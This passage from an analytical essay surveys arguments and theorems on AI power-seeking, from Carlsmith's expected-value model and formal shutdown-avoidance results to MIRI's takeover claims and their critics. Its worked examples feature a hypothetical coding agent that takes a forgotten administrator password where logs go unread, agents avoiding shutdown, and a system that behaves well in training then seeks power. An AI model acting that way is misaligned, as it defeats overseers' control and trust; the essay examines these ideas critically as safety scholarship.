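Carlsmith's framework has no figures in it, but invented ones show how it works. Let S be the value of success to the agent, F the value of failure, N the value of cooperating, and p the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Let c be the cost to the agent of doing what the path requires, which it pays whether or not it succeeds. An agent that maximises expected value goes rogue if

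pS + (1 − p)F − c > N

If success is worth 1, failure 0 and cooperation 0.2, and the agent has no scruples (c = 0), the condition becomes p > 0.2.

Suppose the software company gives its coding agent a longer job, to keep the product running fast for the next three months, and the agent cares only about this result. Permanent administrator access would help because the agent could stop waiting for approvals. In one deployment, passwords expire after every task and a security engineer gets an alert whenever a new account appears. The agent puts its chance of gaining and keeping access at 0.02. It values an attempt at 0.02 and cooperation at 0.2, so it cooperates.

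Another team runs the same model with the same instructions, but has left an old administrator password in a configuration file and never reads the logs. Here the agent estimates that an attempt has a 0.3 chance of success. That makes an attempt worth more than cooperation, so the agent takes the password.

Suppose next that the agent has an intrinsic aversion to using access nobody gave it. An aversion of size c raises the threshold by c. An aversion of 0.05 changes neither prediction, while one of 0.15 makes the agent cooperate in both deployments. If the aversion exceeded 0.8, the agent would not make the attempt even if it were certain to succeed. The table also shows two other changes, each made to the original agent without this aversion.

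| Change | Chance of success needed | Where the chance is 0.02 | Where the chance is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | cooperates | takes access |
| Aversion of 0.05 | 0.25 | cooperates | takes access |
| Aversion of 0.15 | 0.35 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Failure worth −0.5 | 0.47 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Cooperation worth 0.4 | 0.40 | cooperates | cooperates |

The company can therefore limit the agent's options, for example by deleting the old password, or change its motivations, for example by training in a stronger aversion. Carlsmith calls these option control and motivation control, and thinks alignment writers have focused too much on extreme versions of each. Societies use both against crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

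Every entry in the 0.02 column is the same, whether or not the model has scruples, so good behaviour in the well-guarded deployment would be a poor reason to move the model to the careless team. Bostrom gives a more extreme version of this warning. An agent may cooperate only because cooperation serves its goal, and if destroying humanity would later serve that goal better, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

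The agent also acts on its own estimate of its chance of success, which may be wrong. If it estimates 0.3 when the true chance is 0.02, it will make the attempt and probably get caught.

These are illustrations, and the company could not simply look up N or c for its model. Carlsmith assumes that AI systems give more weight to likelier results and that one can consider the four attitudes more or less separately, but not that the systems strictly maximise expected value or have consistent utility functions.

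### When an agent could hardly fail

Much of the classic literature could leave out most of this calculation because it was about a superintelligence with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which the agent can take over very easily and by many different routes. Failure then hardly matters, because p is close to 1. Inhibitions matter less too, since the agent can probably find a route they don't rule out. For example, if it refuses to lie, it may find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as lying.

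The remaining question is whether the agent values success more than cooperation. If p, the probability of success, is 0.99 and the agent loses nothing along the way, an agent that values success at 1 and cooperation at 0.95 would still attempt a takeover. In this case, even a weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to lead to an attempt.

Carlsmith has doubts about both simplifications. If developers had good control over an agent's inhibitions, ruling out hacking, manipulation and anything people would disapprove of on the spot might block most routes. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast. But he does not take this for granted, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and could help guard against that agent.

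Tarsney reaches a compatible conclusion more formally, by proving that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. The coding agent might have to choose between access to the customer database and a larger computing budget. Each would let it do things the other would not, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal may be unable to tell which gives it more power, and so can't use convergence to predict its choice. Tarsney argues that convergence becomes more predictive when agents have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, but the coding agent's ordinary choices offer nothing close to that.

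## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom did not say how wide a range of goals his convergent means would serve. Several researchers have since tried to make the claim exact enough to prove. They define a space of possible goals, describe a choice, and calculate the share of goals for which the best option is the one that leaves the agent with more power. The disputes are mostly about what that share implies for an agent that somebody has built.

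### Options and visit distributions

Turner and colleagues first separate what an agent can do from what it wants. A policy's visit distribution records how often the policy puts the agent in each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose an agent starts in a lobby, walks into a room and stays there forever, and γ is 0.9. The lobby gets one visit at full weight. The room gets 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. The value of this policy is therefore

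1 × R(lobby) + 9 × R(room)

for any reward function R. The set of visit distributions available from a state amounts to a list of the agent's options there. Some options never matter, because no reward function makes them the single best choice. If the agent can stay in either of two rooms, for instance, walking back and forth between them is never better than staying in the better room.

### A formula for power

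The power of a state s is then the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor at the front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

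Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a value of 10R, where R is that state's reward. Subtracting R leaves 9R, and multiplying by the front factor of 1/9 gives R, which averages 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay where it is forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it will choose the state with the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3. With three states where it could stay forever, the average would be 3/4.

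These figures depend on the assumed distribution of reward functions. If that distribution included only functions that place all the reward in the shutdown state, shutdown would have the highest possible POWER.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues get around this by counting permutations. A permutation of a reward function assigns the same rewards to the states in a different order. All the permutations of one reward function form its orbit. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many members as the opposite comparison does.

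The main result about options concerns two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose the larger part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller part, once the states are relabelled by swapping them in pairs. Then for most reward functions, entering the larger part is at least as good as entering the smaller one, and it also leads to at least as much POWER. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller part with one that favours the larger part, by swapping the rewards between the smaller part and its copy. Since no two reward functions get the same partner, at least as many favour the larger part as the smaller one.

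The first theorem holds for any discount rate, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it to apply. A second theorem applies more widely, though only to perfectly patient agents, which maximise their average reward over an endless future. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. So for any single state in which the agent could stay forever, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else, as long as there are other such states. Modellers often represent shutdown as a single state of this kind, and in those models most reward functions favour avoiding it.

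As a simplified case, suppose a patient agent can end up shut down or in one of three other lasting states, A, B and C. The rewards are exchangeable, which means that every way of assigning the same four numbers to the four states is equally likely. If the numbers are 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 possible assignments, and shutdown gets the 3 in six of them. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and avoiding it with probability 3/4.

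State A is also best with probability only 1/4, so shutdown is as likely to be best as any other single state. But the agent can never leave shutdown, although it may be able to leave A. To end up in A, B or C, it must therefore never enter shutdown.

### What the proofs leave open

An action that leads to more POWER can be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. When rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the action that leads to less POWER is better for two-thirds of reward functions, because for those the other action is a detour.

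The definition also assumes that the agent can find its best policy. By that standard, anyone who picks lottery numbers has the power to win, since some policy picks the right ones. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the power of an agent with limited knowledge by the best policy it knows of. In their example, the agent can end up in five places, two of them hidden among an astronomical number of useless actions. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's power in the starting state is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the places, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. A forgotten password gives the coding agent no power in this sense until the agent finds it.

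Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER means taking power from anyone else.

### Agents that do not optimise

No trained system plans perfectly, so Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It treats an agent as any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n permutations do this and never produce the same new setting twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

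"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" uses a simplified Pac-Man game in which the player either dies to a ghost straight away or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a player that maximises utility dies under two of them and survives under four. This player is retargetable, but so is one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1, and so is one that picks among the three outcomes at random. The random player has no goal, and it usually survives because two of the three outcomes are fruits.

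A player that always dies, whatever its setting, is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call this rule "stubborn", and a stubborn rule could be what a developer wants. Engineers redirect the coding agent with every new task, so it is highly retargetable in many respects. But if its developer succeeded in training it to stop whenever an engineer tells it to, changing the task would not change that decision.

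Retargetability, in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, is a property of the training process, so the developer might instead have trained a model that resists being stopped. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. That would be a reason to worry about what developers might build in future, but it is weak evidence about a model whose training already made it stop on request.

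### Goals that fit the training data

A goal that a system learns has to fit the rewards it received in training. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) add this constraint to the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider an agent trained by reinforcement learning that then meets a new situation, in which it can shut down or carry on. They show that changing the agent's goal can make it avoid shutdown without changing any reward it received in training.

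The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can reach and then visit again and again. If neither state came up in training, the swap doesn't change the training rewards. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10 once, and the other state is five steps away and gives 1 per step forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, going to the other state is worth 0.9⁵ × 1 ÷ 0.1, or about 5.9, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, going there is worth about 59 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent avoids shutdown.

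The swap stops the agent from shutting down only if the discount factor γ gives future reward enough weight. If γ is 0.5, the other state is worth only about 0.6 even after the swap, so the agent still shuts down.

This improves on counting every possible reward function, and it shows that good behaviour in training may not determine an agent's attitude to shutdown. However, knowing that many goals fit the training data doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce each one, and rival accounts of training differ on that. A developer could also include shutdowns in training, and the swap would then change the training rewards.

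### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems are correct, they do not support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. An agent with more power in the formal sense is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be harmless, such as saving the whales. He also objects, more technically, that the theorems' counts depend on how the modeler represents the possible states.

He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the result about options implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

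Suppose Dreamland has nine states in the simplified case. The agent can then end up in any of twelve states, and if all the rewards are exchangeable, one of the nine harmless states is best with probability 9/12. The chance that the agent avoids the harmless option falls from 3/4 to 1/4, although the only change is that a switched-off machine now has nine possible states instead of one.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much alike and would value them similarly, in which case they can no longer conclude that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

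The best reply builds on the second option. Many goals concern something outside the agent, such as repaired software or cured patients. Which sheep the agent counts is irrelevant to such a goal, so the nine states would have the same reward and count as one. States A, B and C could still differ in ways that matter to the goal. The probability of entering Dreamland would then return to 1/4. On this view, counting states is reasonable as long as states are treated as distinct only when they differ in ways that matter to likely goals.

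I think this reply preserves the conclusion, but only by making it depend on facts about agents' goals. The claim that agents will mostly care about the outside world is plausible, but it needs separate support.

The same problem arises with the coding agent. Its session can end with the repository in thousands of different conditions, some with the fault repaired and some without. If a modeller represents all these endings as one shutdown state, most reward functions will favour avoiding it. If the modeller instead gives each condition of the repository two lasting states, one with the agent running and one with it switched off, as many reward functions will favour shutdown as favour avoiding it. An agent rewarded only for a repaired repository may be indifferent between running and being switched off once the fault is repaired.

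### What reshuffled values show about a real agent

Thorstad's other main objection is to inferring how an actual agent will behave from a count of permutations of its values. An agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the reshuffled values instead.

Thorstad's example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. One of the crimes comes out best in 18 of the 24 ways of reassigning the four numbers, or three in four. That fraction is clearly not his chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not raise his chance. Thorstad thinks an advanced agent that had learned morality substantially but imperfectly could be similarly unlikely to have acquired the reassigned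 values.

Krakovna and Kramár's work provides a partial answer, since the goals in their argument are at least consistent with the training. Thorstad could respond that someone who has never had the chance to commit murder is still not as likely to enjoy it as to abhor it, because upbringing shapes people's attitudes to situations they have never faced. Whether training shapes a model's attitudes in the same way is an empirical question.

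*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further in reply, arguing that training could favour power-seeking. Suppose a very capable system has far-reaching goals that people would not want, and it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would behave well during training and earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals that led it to do so. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. If this is right, assuming that goals are random is too optimistic. But this is an argument rather than a theorem, and it assumes that the system already has such goals and understands its situation.

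### Random desires without a bias towards survival

Even with random goals, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds little support for Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia about whose desires we know nothing. He describes every way the world could turn out as a possible world and makes three assumptions about how well each world satisfies her:

- We expect every world to satisfy her desires equally well.
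- For each world, her satisfaction is as likely to exceed that expected level by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Her satisfaction in one world is independent of her satisfaction in the others, so learning that she loves one of them gives us no information about the rest.

In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is survival and the other is suicide.

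This result is consistent with the simplified case, where avoiding shutdown was best three times in four, because in this example the whole advantage of staying on comes from being able to choose among A, B and C afterwards. If a random process makes that choice instead, an agent whose desires meet Gallow's assumptions prefers shutdown half the time. If the agent makes the choice itself, and the values of shutdown, A, B and C come from the same distribution, the figure falls to a quarter.

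Gallow finds three biases in how Sia would choose, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. Her expected satisfaction from a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages tend to fall in the middle, so a gamble is less often the best option and less often the worst. The effect can be small. In his illustration, which assumes normally distributed desires, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that in a one-off choice among n acts, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of picking any given act, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

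Another bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she will certainly choose prize a if she changes her desires, and can choose either a or b if she keeps them. Changing them then has one possible result, while keeping them gives her the better of two. If the values of these three results come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

The agent is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is only a one in ten chance that today's is, so she will probably wait.

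Gallow argues that this last bias is not a desire for survival. In one game, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Killing off humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on her. And an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anybody says either.

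### How much depends on independence?

The independence assumption is disputable. An agent that wants working software will value almost every world in which the software works, so how it values one such world is good evidence of how it values another. Gallow wants a probability distribution with no bias towards particular desires, and he includes independence among the conditions for random sampling. Tarsney also wants to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, but he deliberately does not assume independence.

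Dropping the independence assumption, so that related worlds have related values, does not change the 50/50 result if every pattern of desires is as likely as its exact opposite. An agent that wants as much working software as possible is then as likely as one that wants as little as possible. Whenever the first prefers act 1 to act 2, the second prefers act 2 to act 1, so the odds stay even. A bias towards gathering resources in a one-off choice therefore requires assuming that opposite goals are not equally likely. That assumption is easy to justify for real systems, because developers train agents to produce working software, not to prevent it. But this justification relies on information about training, not on reasoning from random desires.

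The bias towards later choices is more sensitive to how similar the worlds are, which is the Dreamland problem again. If Sia would value the nine later prizes almost equally, they count as little more than one prize, and the chance that she waits falls from nine in ten to about one in two.

### Four kinds of power

Tarsney defends more of the convergence thesis than Gallow does. The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern rewards that add up over time, and an older theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares concerns an agent that allocates resources among separate regions. Tarsney wants a result that depends on neither set-up. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it could bring about. What he calls a random agent maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities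 in advance, and gives no probability to complete indifference.

He then defines four ways in which a position X can give more power than a position Y, and proves how a random agent would choose between the two:

| Notion of power | X gives more power than Y if | The random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | more often than Y |
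| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range of X's, so X allows some improvement in every direction | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after one relabels the outcomes | at least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after one relabels the outcomes | more often than Y |

Survival usually counts as more power by inclusion, under the idealised assumption that an agent could stay alive, do nothing, and get the same result as if it had died. Money or computing power that helped with every possible goal would come close to interiority. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit either notion, because most actions rule out some options.

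Relabelling makes more positions comparable, but a position that offers more after relabelling may be no more likely to be preferred. Suppose Y gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of three outcomes, while X offers a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the names of the first two outcomes in X makes it offer everything Y does and more. Yet the agent prefers X only if it likes the second outcome better than the first, which is as likely as not.

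### Why no complete ranking predicts choice

Tarsney proves that, with three or more outcomes, no measure that gives each position a single number for its power can always predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. With four outcomes, the proof goes as follows.

The agent can choose removal, which lets it rule out one outcome and gives each of the other three a chance of 1/3. Or it can choose a boost, which gives one outcome of its choice a chance of 1/2 and each of the others a chance of 1/6. Consider an agent that dislikes one outcome, with utility 0, and is perfectly happy with the other three, with utility 1. Then consider one that likes a single outcome and gets nothing from the rest. Their expected utilities are:

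| Agent | Removal | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers removal, and the agent that is hard to please prefers the boost. Consider a population made up almost entirely of easily pleased agents, in which every outcome is equally likely to be the one an agent dislikes. This population treats all outcomes alike, and so does a similar population of agents that are hard to please. A ranking that favors either option is therefore wrong for one of the populations, and a ranking that ties them is wrong for both. Predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agents' goals.

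Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position can be better for it, however easily it is pleased. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power, convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what agents will do.

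An agent can have even absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they will accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### How the assumptions fit the coding agent

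Each of these results still needs assumptions about the agent or its surroundings, and the coding agent meets few of them.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Does the coding agent meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The agent sees all of a finite environment and acts optimally, and every permutation of rewards counts equally. For avoiding shutdown, the agent is also perfectly patient and shutdown is a single lasting state. | No. It sees only part of a changing environment and plans imperfectly, and many of its tasks are short. |
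| Turner and Tadepalli | A change of setting can redirect the agent's decision, and every permutation counts equally. | In part. New tasks redirect its work but may not change a trained habit of stopping on request. |
| Krakovna and Kramár | Reinforcement learning gave the agent a goal, the training rewards leave its attitude to shutdown open, and it gives enough weight to the future. A probability also requires assumptions about which fitting goal training produces. | Unknown. The answer depends on whether its training included shutdowns and how far ahead it plans. |
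| Gallow | The agent is ideally rational, and its desires are random, symmetric and independent across worlds. | No. Its developer trained it to complete useful work. |
| Tarsney | The agent maximises expected utility and expects its utilities to stay the same, its goals come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, and one option gives more power by one of the four definitions. | Mostly not. Its training favours some outcomes, and many of its choices involve trade-offs that none of the four definitions ranks. |

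## Predicting the outcome without predicting the steps

The power-seeking theorems support few predictions about the coding agent's individual choices. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an observer can foresee where a superintelligence will end up without foreseeing any of its moves. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development.

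### Stockfish

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Only someone who plays at least as well as Stockfish could predict its moves, but it is easy to predict that it will win. The page applies the same reasoning to an AI that acts on the wider world, arguing that the smarter the AI is, the harder its exact actions are to predict, and the more confidently we can predict that it will reach its goal.

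An amateur playing Stockfish can predict the result better than the moves, even though the moves determine the result. If he imagines the game in advance by asking, at each of Stockfish's turns, what he would play himself, the imagined game comes out roughly even. He would still be right to bet on Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine every possible game, but nobody can examine all those games, and a stronger player knows more about them than a weaker one. When Stockfish makes a move that looks pointless, the amateur should conclude that he has missed something and that his position is worse than he thought.

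MIRI's *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish as a model of what long, difficult tasks require. Stockfish always plays to win, changes its plans as soon as the opponent interferes, and prepares for obstacles in advance. MIRI argues that in a large world where plans keep going wrong, a system can reliably finish long projects only if it is skilled at getting around obstacles and disposed to keep trying. People who found ChatGPT not very goal-oriented also tended to find it bad at long projects, and MIRI thinks the two observations are connected. To a system like this, a person who wants to switch it off or change its goal is one more obstacle. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

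### What the comparison with chess requires

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, questioned the comparison in the comments on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy. He asked whether humanity is playing a zero-sum game against AI, and why all the people would be on one side and all the AI systems on the other. He also asked whether the AI wants to win at all, and whether winning would mean having more resources than humans do or killing everyone.

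In chess, the rules set the goal, so everybody knows that Stockfish is trying to checkmate its opponent. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the eventual preferences of advanced AI as "practically impossible to predict", in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). If we can't predict an AI's goals, we can't infer the outcome from the claim that it will achieve them. To conclude that people will go extinct, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that nearly every outcome an AI might pursue would be fatal to people, which is the strongest form of instrumental convergence.

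The comparison also requires a decisive advantage, which skill can't secure from every position. If Stockfish has only its king left, it will lose to any beginner who has a king and queen and knows the standard checkmate. A superintelligence's starting position would depend on the hardware, money and access people had given it, and on who else had comparable systems.

Chess is also a closed game. Stockfish's opponent may not add pieces, consult a second engine, change the rules halfway through or unplug the computer, but people could do the equivalent of all these things to an AI system. A defender of the comparison could reply that an open world also gives the AI moves that nobody has thought of, and that this helps the cleverer side more. That may be true, but chess results are not evidence for it. Predictions that Stockfish will win also rest on a long record of games, and no such record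 exists for superintelligence.

### Danger in the space of plans

Some writers try to avoid any premise about the AI's goals. Zack M. Davis has described instrumental convergence as a fact about the possible plans, and therefore about reality rather than AI psychology. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a fuller version in 2023. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and known only to achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as fast emulation of whole human brains on computers. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, and that the danger therefore lies in the task itself.

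Turner, whose theorems Davis's remark might seem to rest on, disagrees in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). By "psychology" he means anything that affects how a system computes its next action. The world limits which plans can work. A man in a hallway with apples behind one door and bananas behind another can't eat both within a few minutes if each door locks behind him, whatever he wants. But the world does not choose a door for him. To predict a choice, Turner argues, one has to assume some rule that takes the set of possible plans and returns one of them. People who locate the danger in the task are tacitly assuming this rule:

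pure success: choose the plan with the highest probability of success

A system could also follow a rule that excludes dangerous plans and picks the most promising of the rest. It would succeed less often, and Turner calls this drop in the probability of success the alignment tax. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether the system accepts the lower chance of success depends on its psychology. For an extreme task like torturing everyone forever, no safe plan exists, so the danger comes from the task. If safe plans work just as well as dangerous ones, the danger comes entirely from the system.

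Suppose the coding agent has to speed up a slow report. It would succeed 90 times in 100 within its permissions and 97 times in 100 with an administrator's forgotten password, a difference of seven percentage points. An agent that follows the pure-success rule uses the password, and one that excludes unauthorised access doesn't. If the engineers grant the permission that the task needs, and the safe plan then also succeeds 97 times in 100, the difference disappears and even the first agent has no reason to prefer the password.

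Turner thinks Davis and Bensinger have confused two kinds of convergence. Instrumental convergence is a claim about goals. To illustrate it, one could imagine a thousand agents with different goals and count how many would want the password. What he calls success-conditioned convergence is a claim about the plans that achieve a single hard goal, and one could list a thousand such plans and count how many are dangerous.

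The second claim doesn't mention an agent, but it still depends on an assumption about psychology. It tells us what to expect only if we know how likely each plan is, and Bensinger's weighting by length is an assumption about how AI systems come up with plans. If 999 in every 1,000 successful plans are dangerous, a system that draws one at random will almost certainly draw a dangerous one. A system that can recognise dangerous plans and keeps drawing until it finds a safe one will need about 1,000 draws on average. The scarcity of safe plans makes the search longer, which is a real problem, but it doesn't determine whether the system ends up with a safe plan.

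### The gas and the sliding door

A commenter on Turner's essay defended the plan-space argument with a comparison from physics. Two equal containers of gas share an opening with a sliding door. Someone closes the door, hoping to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left. He will fail, and the basic explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so lopsided. With only 10,000 particles, fewer than one arrangement in 10²² has that many on the left, and a real container holds vastly more particles. In principle he could track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in one direction only, but that possibility doesn't invalidate the explanation of why he failed.

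Likewise, the fact that most successful plans are deadly might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI's plan was deadly, even though someone could have built an AI that chose differently. The commenter claimed only that Turner had not shown AI to be different from the gas. Turner replied that the problem would still lie in how people generate the plans. The commenter largely accepted this but thought the simpler description could still be fair.

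The comparison holds only if the choice of a plan is unrelated to its safety. The man at the door can't see the particles, so their positions don't affect when he closes it. But developers train models to reject harmful plans, and the coding agent's repair plans look much more like an engineer's than like a random draw from all the plans that would work. The gas is therefore a poor model of the coding agent. It could be a better model of a system whose developers had optimised it very hard for success and little else. Turner allows that such training might produce systems that choose dangerous plans by default, partly because there are so many dangerous plans, but this is a conjecture about training.

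### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett complained in 2024 that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about events before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky's defence was that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. He and his colleagues later extended the complaint to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They consider a theory of how deep learning works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has no testable consequences for earlier systems, though they don't demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence.

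Barnett and colleagues wrote that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendly talk as weak evidence, because developers trained the models to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could explain away anybody's good behaviour. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The example relies on our knowledge that hardly any colleagues are poisoners, and we have no comparable figure for superintelligent machines.

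One reply to Barnett in 2024 was that scientists can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100, though they can't predict the weather two months ahead. But a climate model that covers 2100 also makes predictions for 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it beforehand. Another participant cited a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. Physicists can be this confident because they have watched many such atoms, half of which decay in the first minute. Barnett accepts that some endpoints are easier to predict than the path, but he has seen no argument about AI as good as those from physics and chemistry.

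MIRI's theory could be true even if none of its predictions can be tested in advance. One commenter considered the claim that an AI that pursues virtually any goal well enough will end up killing everyone. Researchers can test this claim only in a small simulated world. In most of these worlds, there are no people, there are no resources worth fighting over, or a simple formula can detect that the simulated people have died and penalize the AI. In each case it is easy to write a safe goal, for reasons that don't carry over to the real world. This explains why the evidence is missing, but the claim still needs other support.

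Barnett and colleagues also dispute that people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a critical gap between systems too weak to resist correction and systems strong enough to defeat humanity, so they think engineers can test their ideas only before the gap. Barnett and colleagues think there will be a long middle stage. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. If they are right, some of the missing evidence should appear during that stage.

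### Rivals that predict the same near future

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who holds a milder version of MIRI's views, argued in the same 2024 discussion that "unfalsifiable" describes a relation between two theories. If MIRI and its more optimistic critics predict the same events until it is too late, the critics' theory is just as hard to test. He thinks this is unfortunate for everyone but no reason to reject MIRI's theory. Another participant objected that the relation isn't symmetrical, because no amount of waiting would refute the theory that Jesus will come again, but his return would immediately refute the opposite theory. Kokotajlo answered that every day without a return counts a little against the first theory.

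Bayes' theorem shows how much an observation counts:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the theory is true ÷ its probability if the rival is true)

Suppose the probability that some company's AI agent deletes a failing test this year is 0.9 under a pessimistic theory and 0.8 under an optimistic one. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should, after seeing it happen, give the pessimistic one a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. Someone who started at 90 per cent should move to 91, and someone who started at 20 per cent should move to 22. Barnett, who put the risk of extinction this century below 20 per cent, and MIRI's leaders could watch this happen and still disagree almost as much as before.

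If no agent deletes a test, the observer who started at 50 per cent should drop to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 33 per cent. The test could therefore lower confidence in the pessimistic theory by more than it could raise it. One participant applied this reasoning to MIRI, arguing that if its researchers have become more confident because of what they observed, other possible observations would have made them less confident, so the theory was testable after all. Another pointed out that people can also change their minds through reasoning alone, as mathematicians do.

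Small pieces of evidence can add up. Ten independent observations like the first would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 76 per cent. But ten deletions by agents running on the same model are not independent, because they may all have the same cause.

An observation that both sides fully expected doesn't favour either. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay made a related point about how much credit MIRI deserves for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their rewards. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a target but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Researchers knew about this problem before MIRI existed, so further cases are poor evidence for MIRI's theory in particular.

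### The coding agent next month

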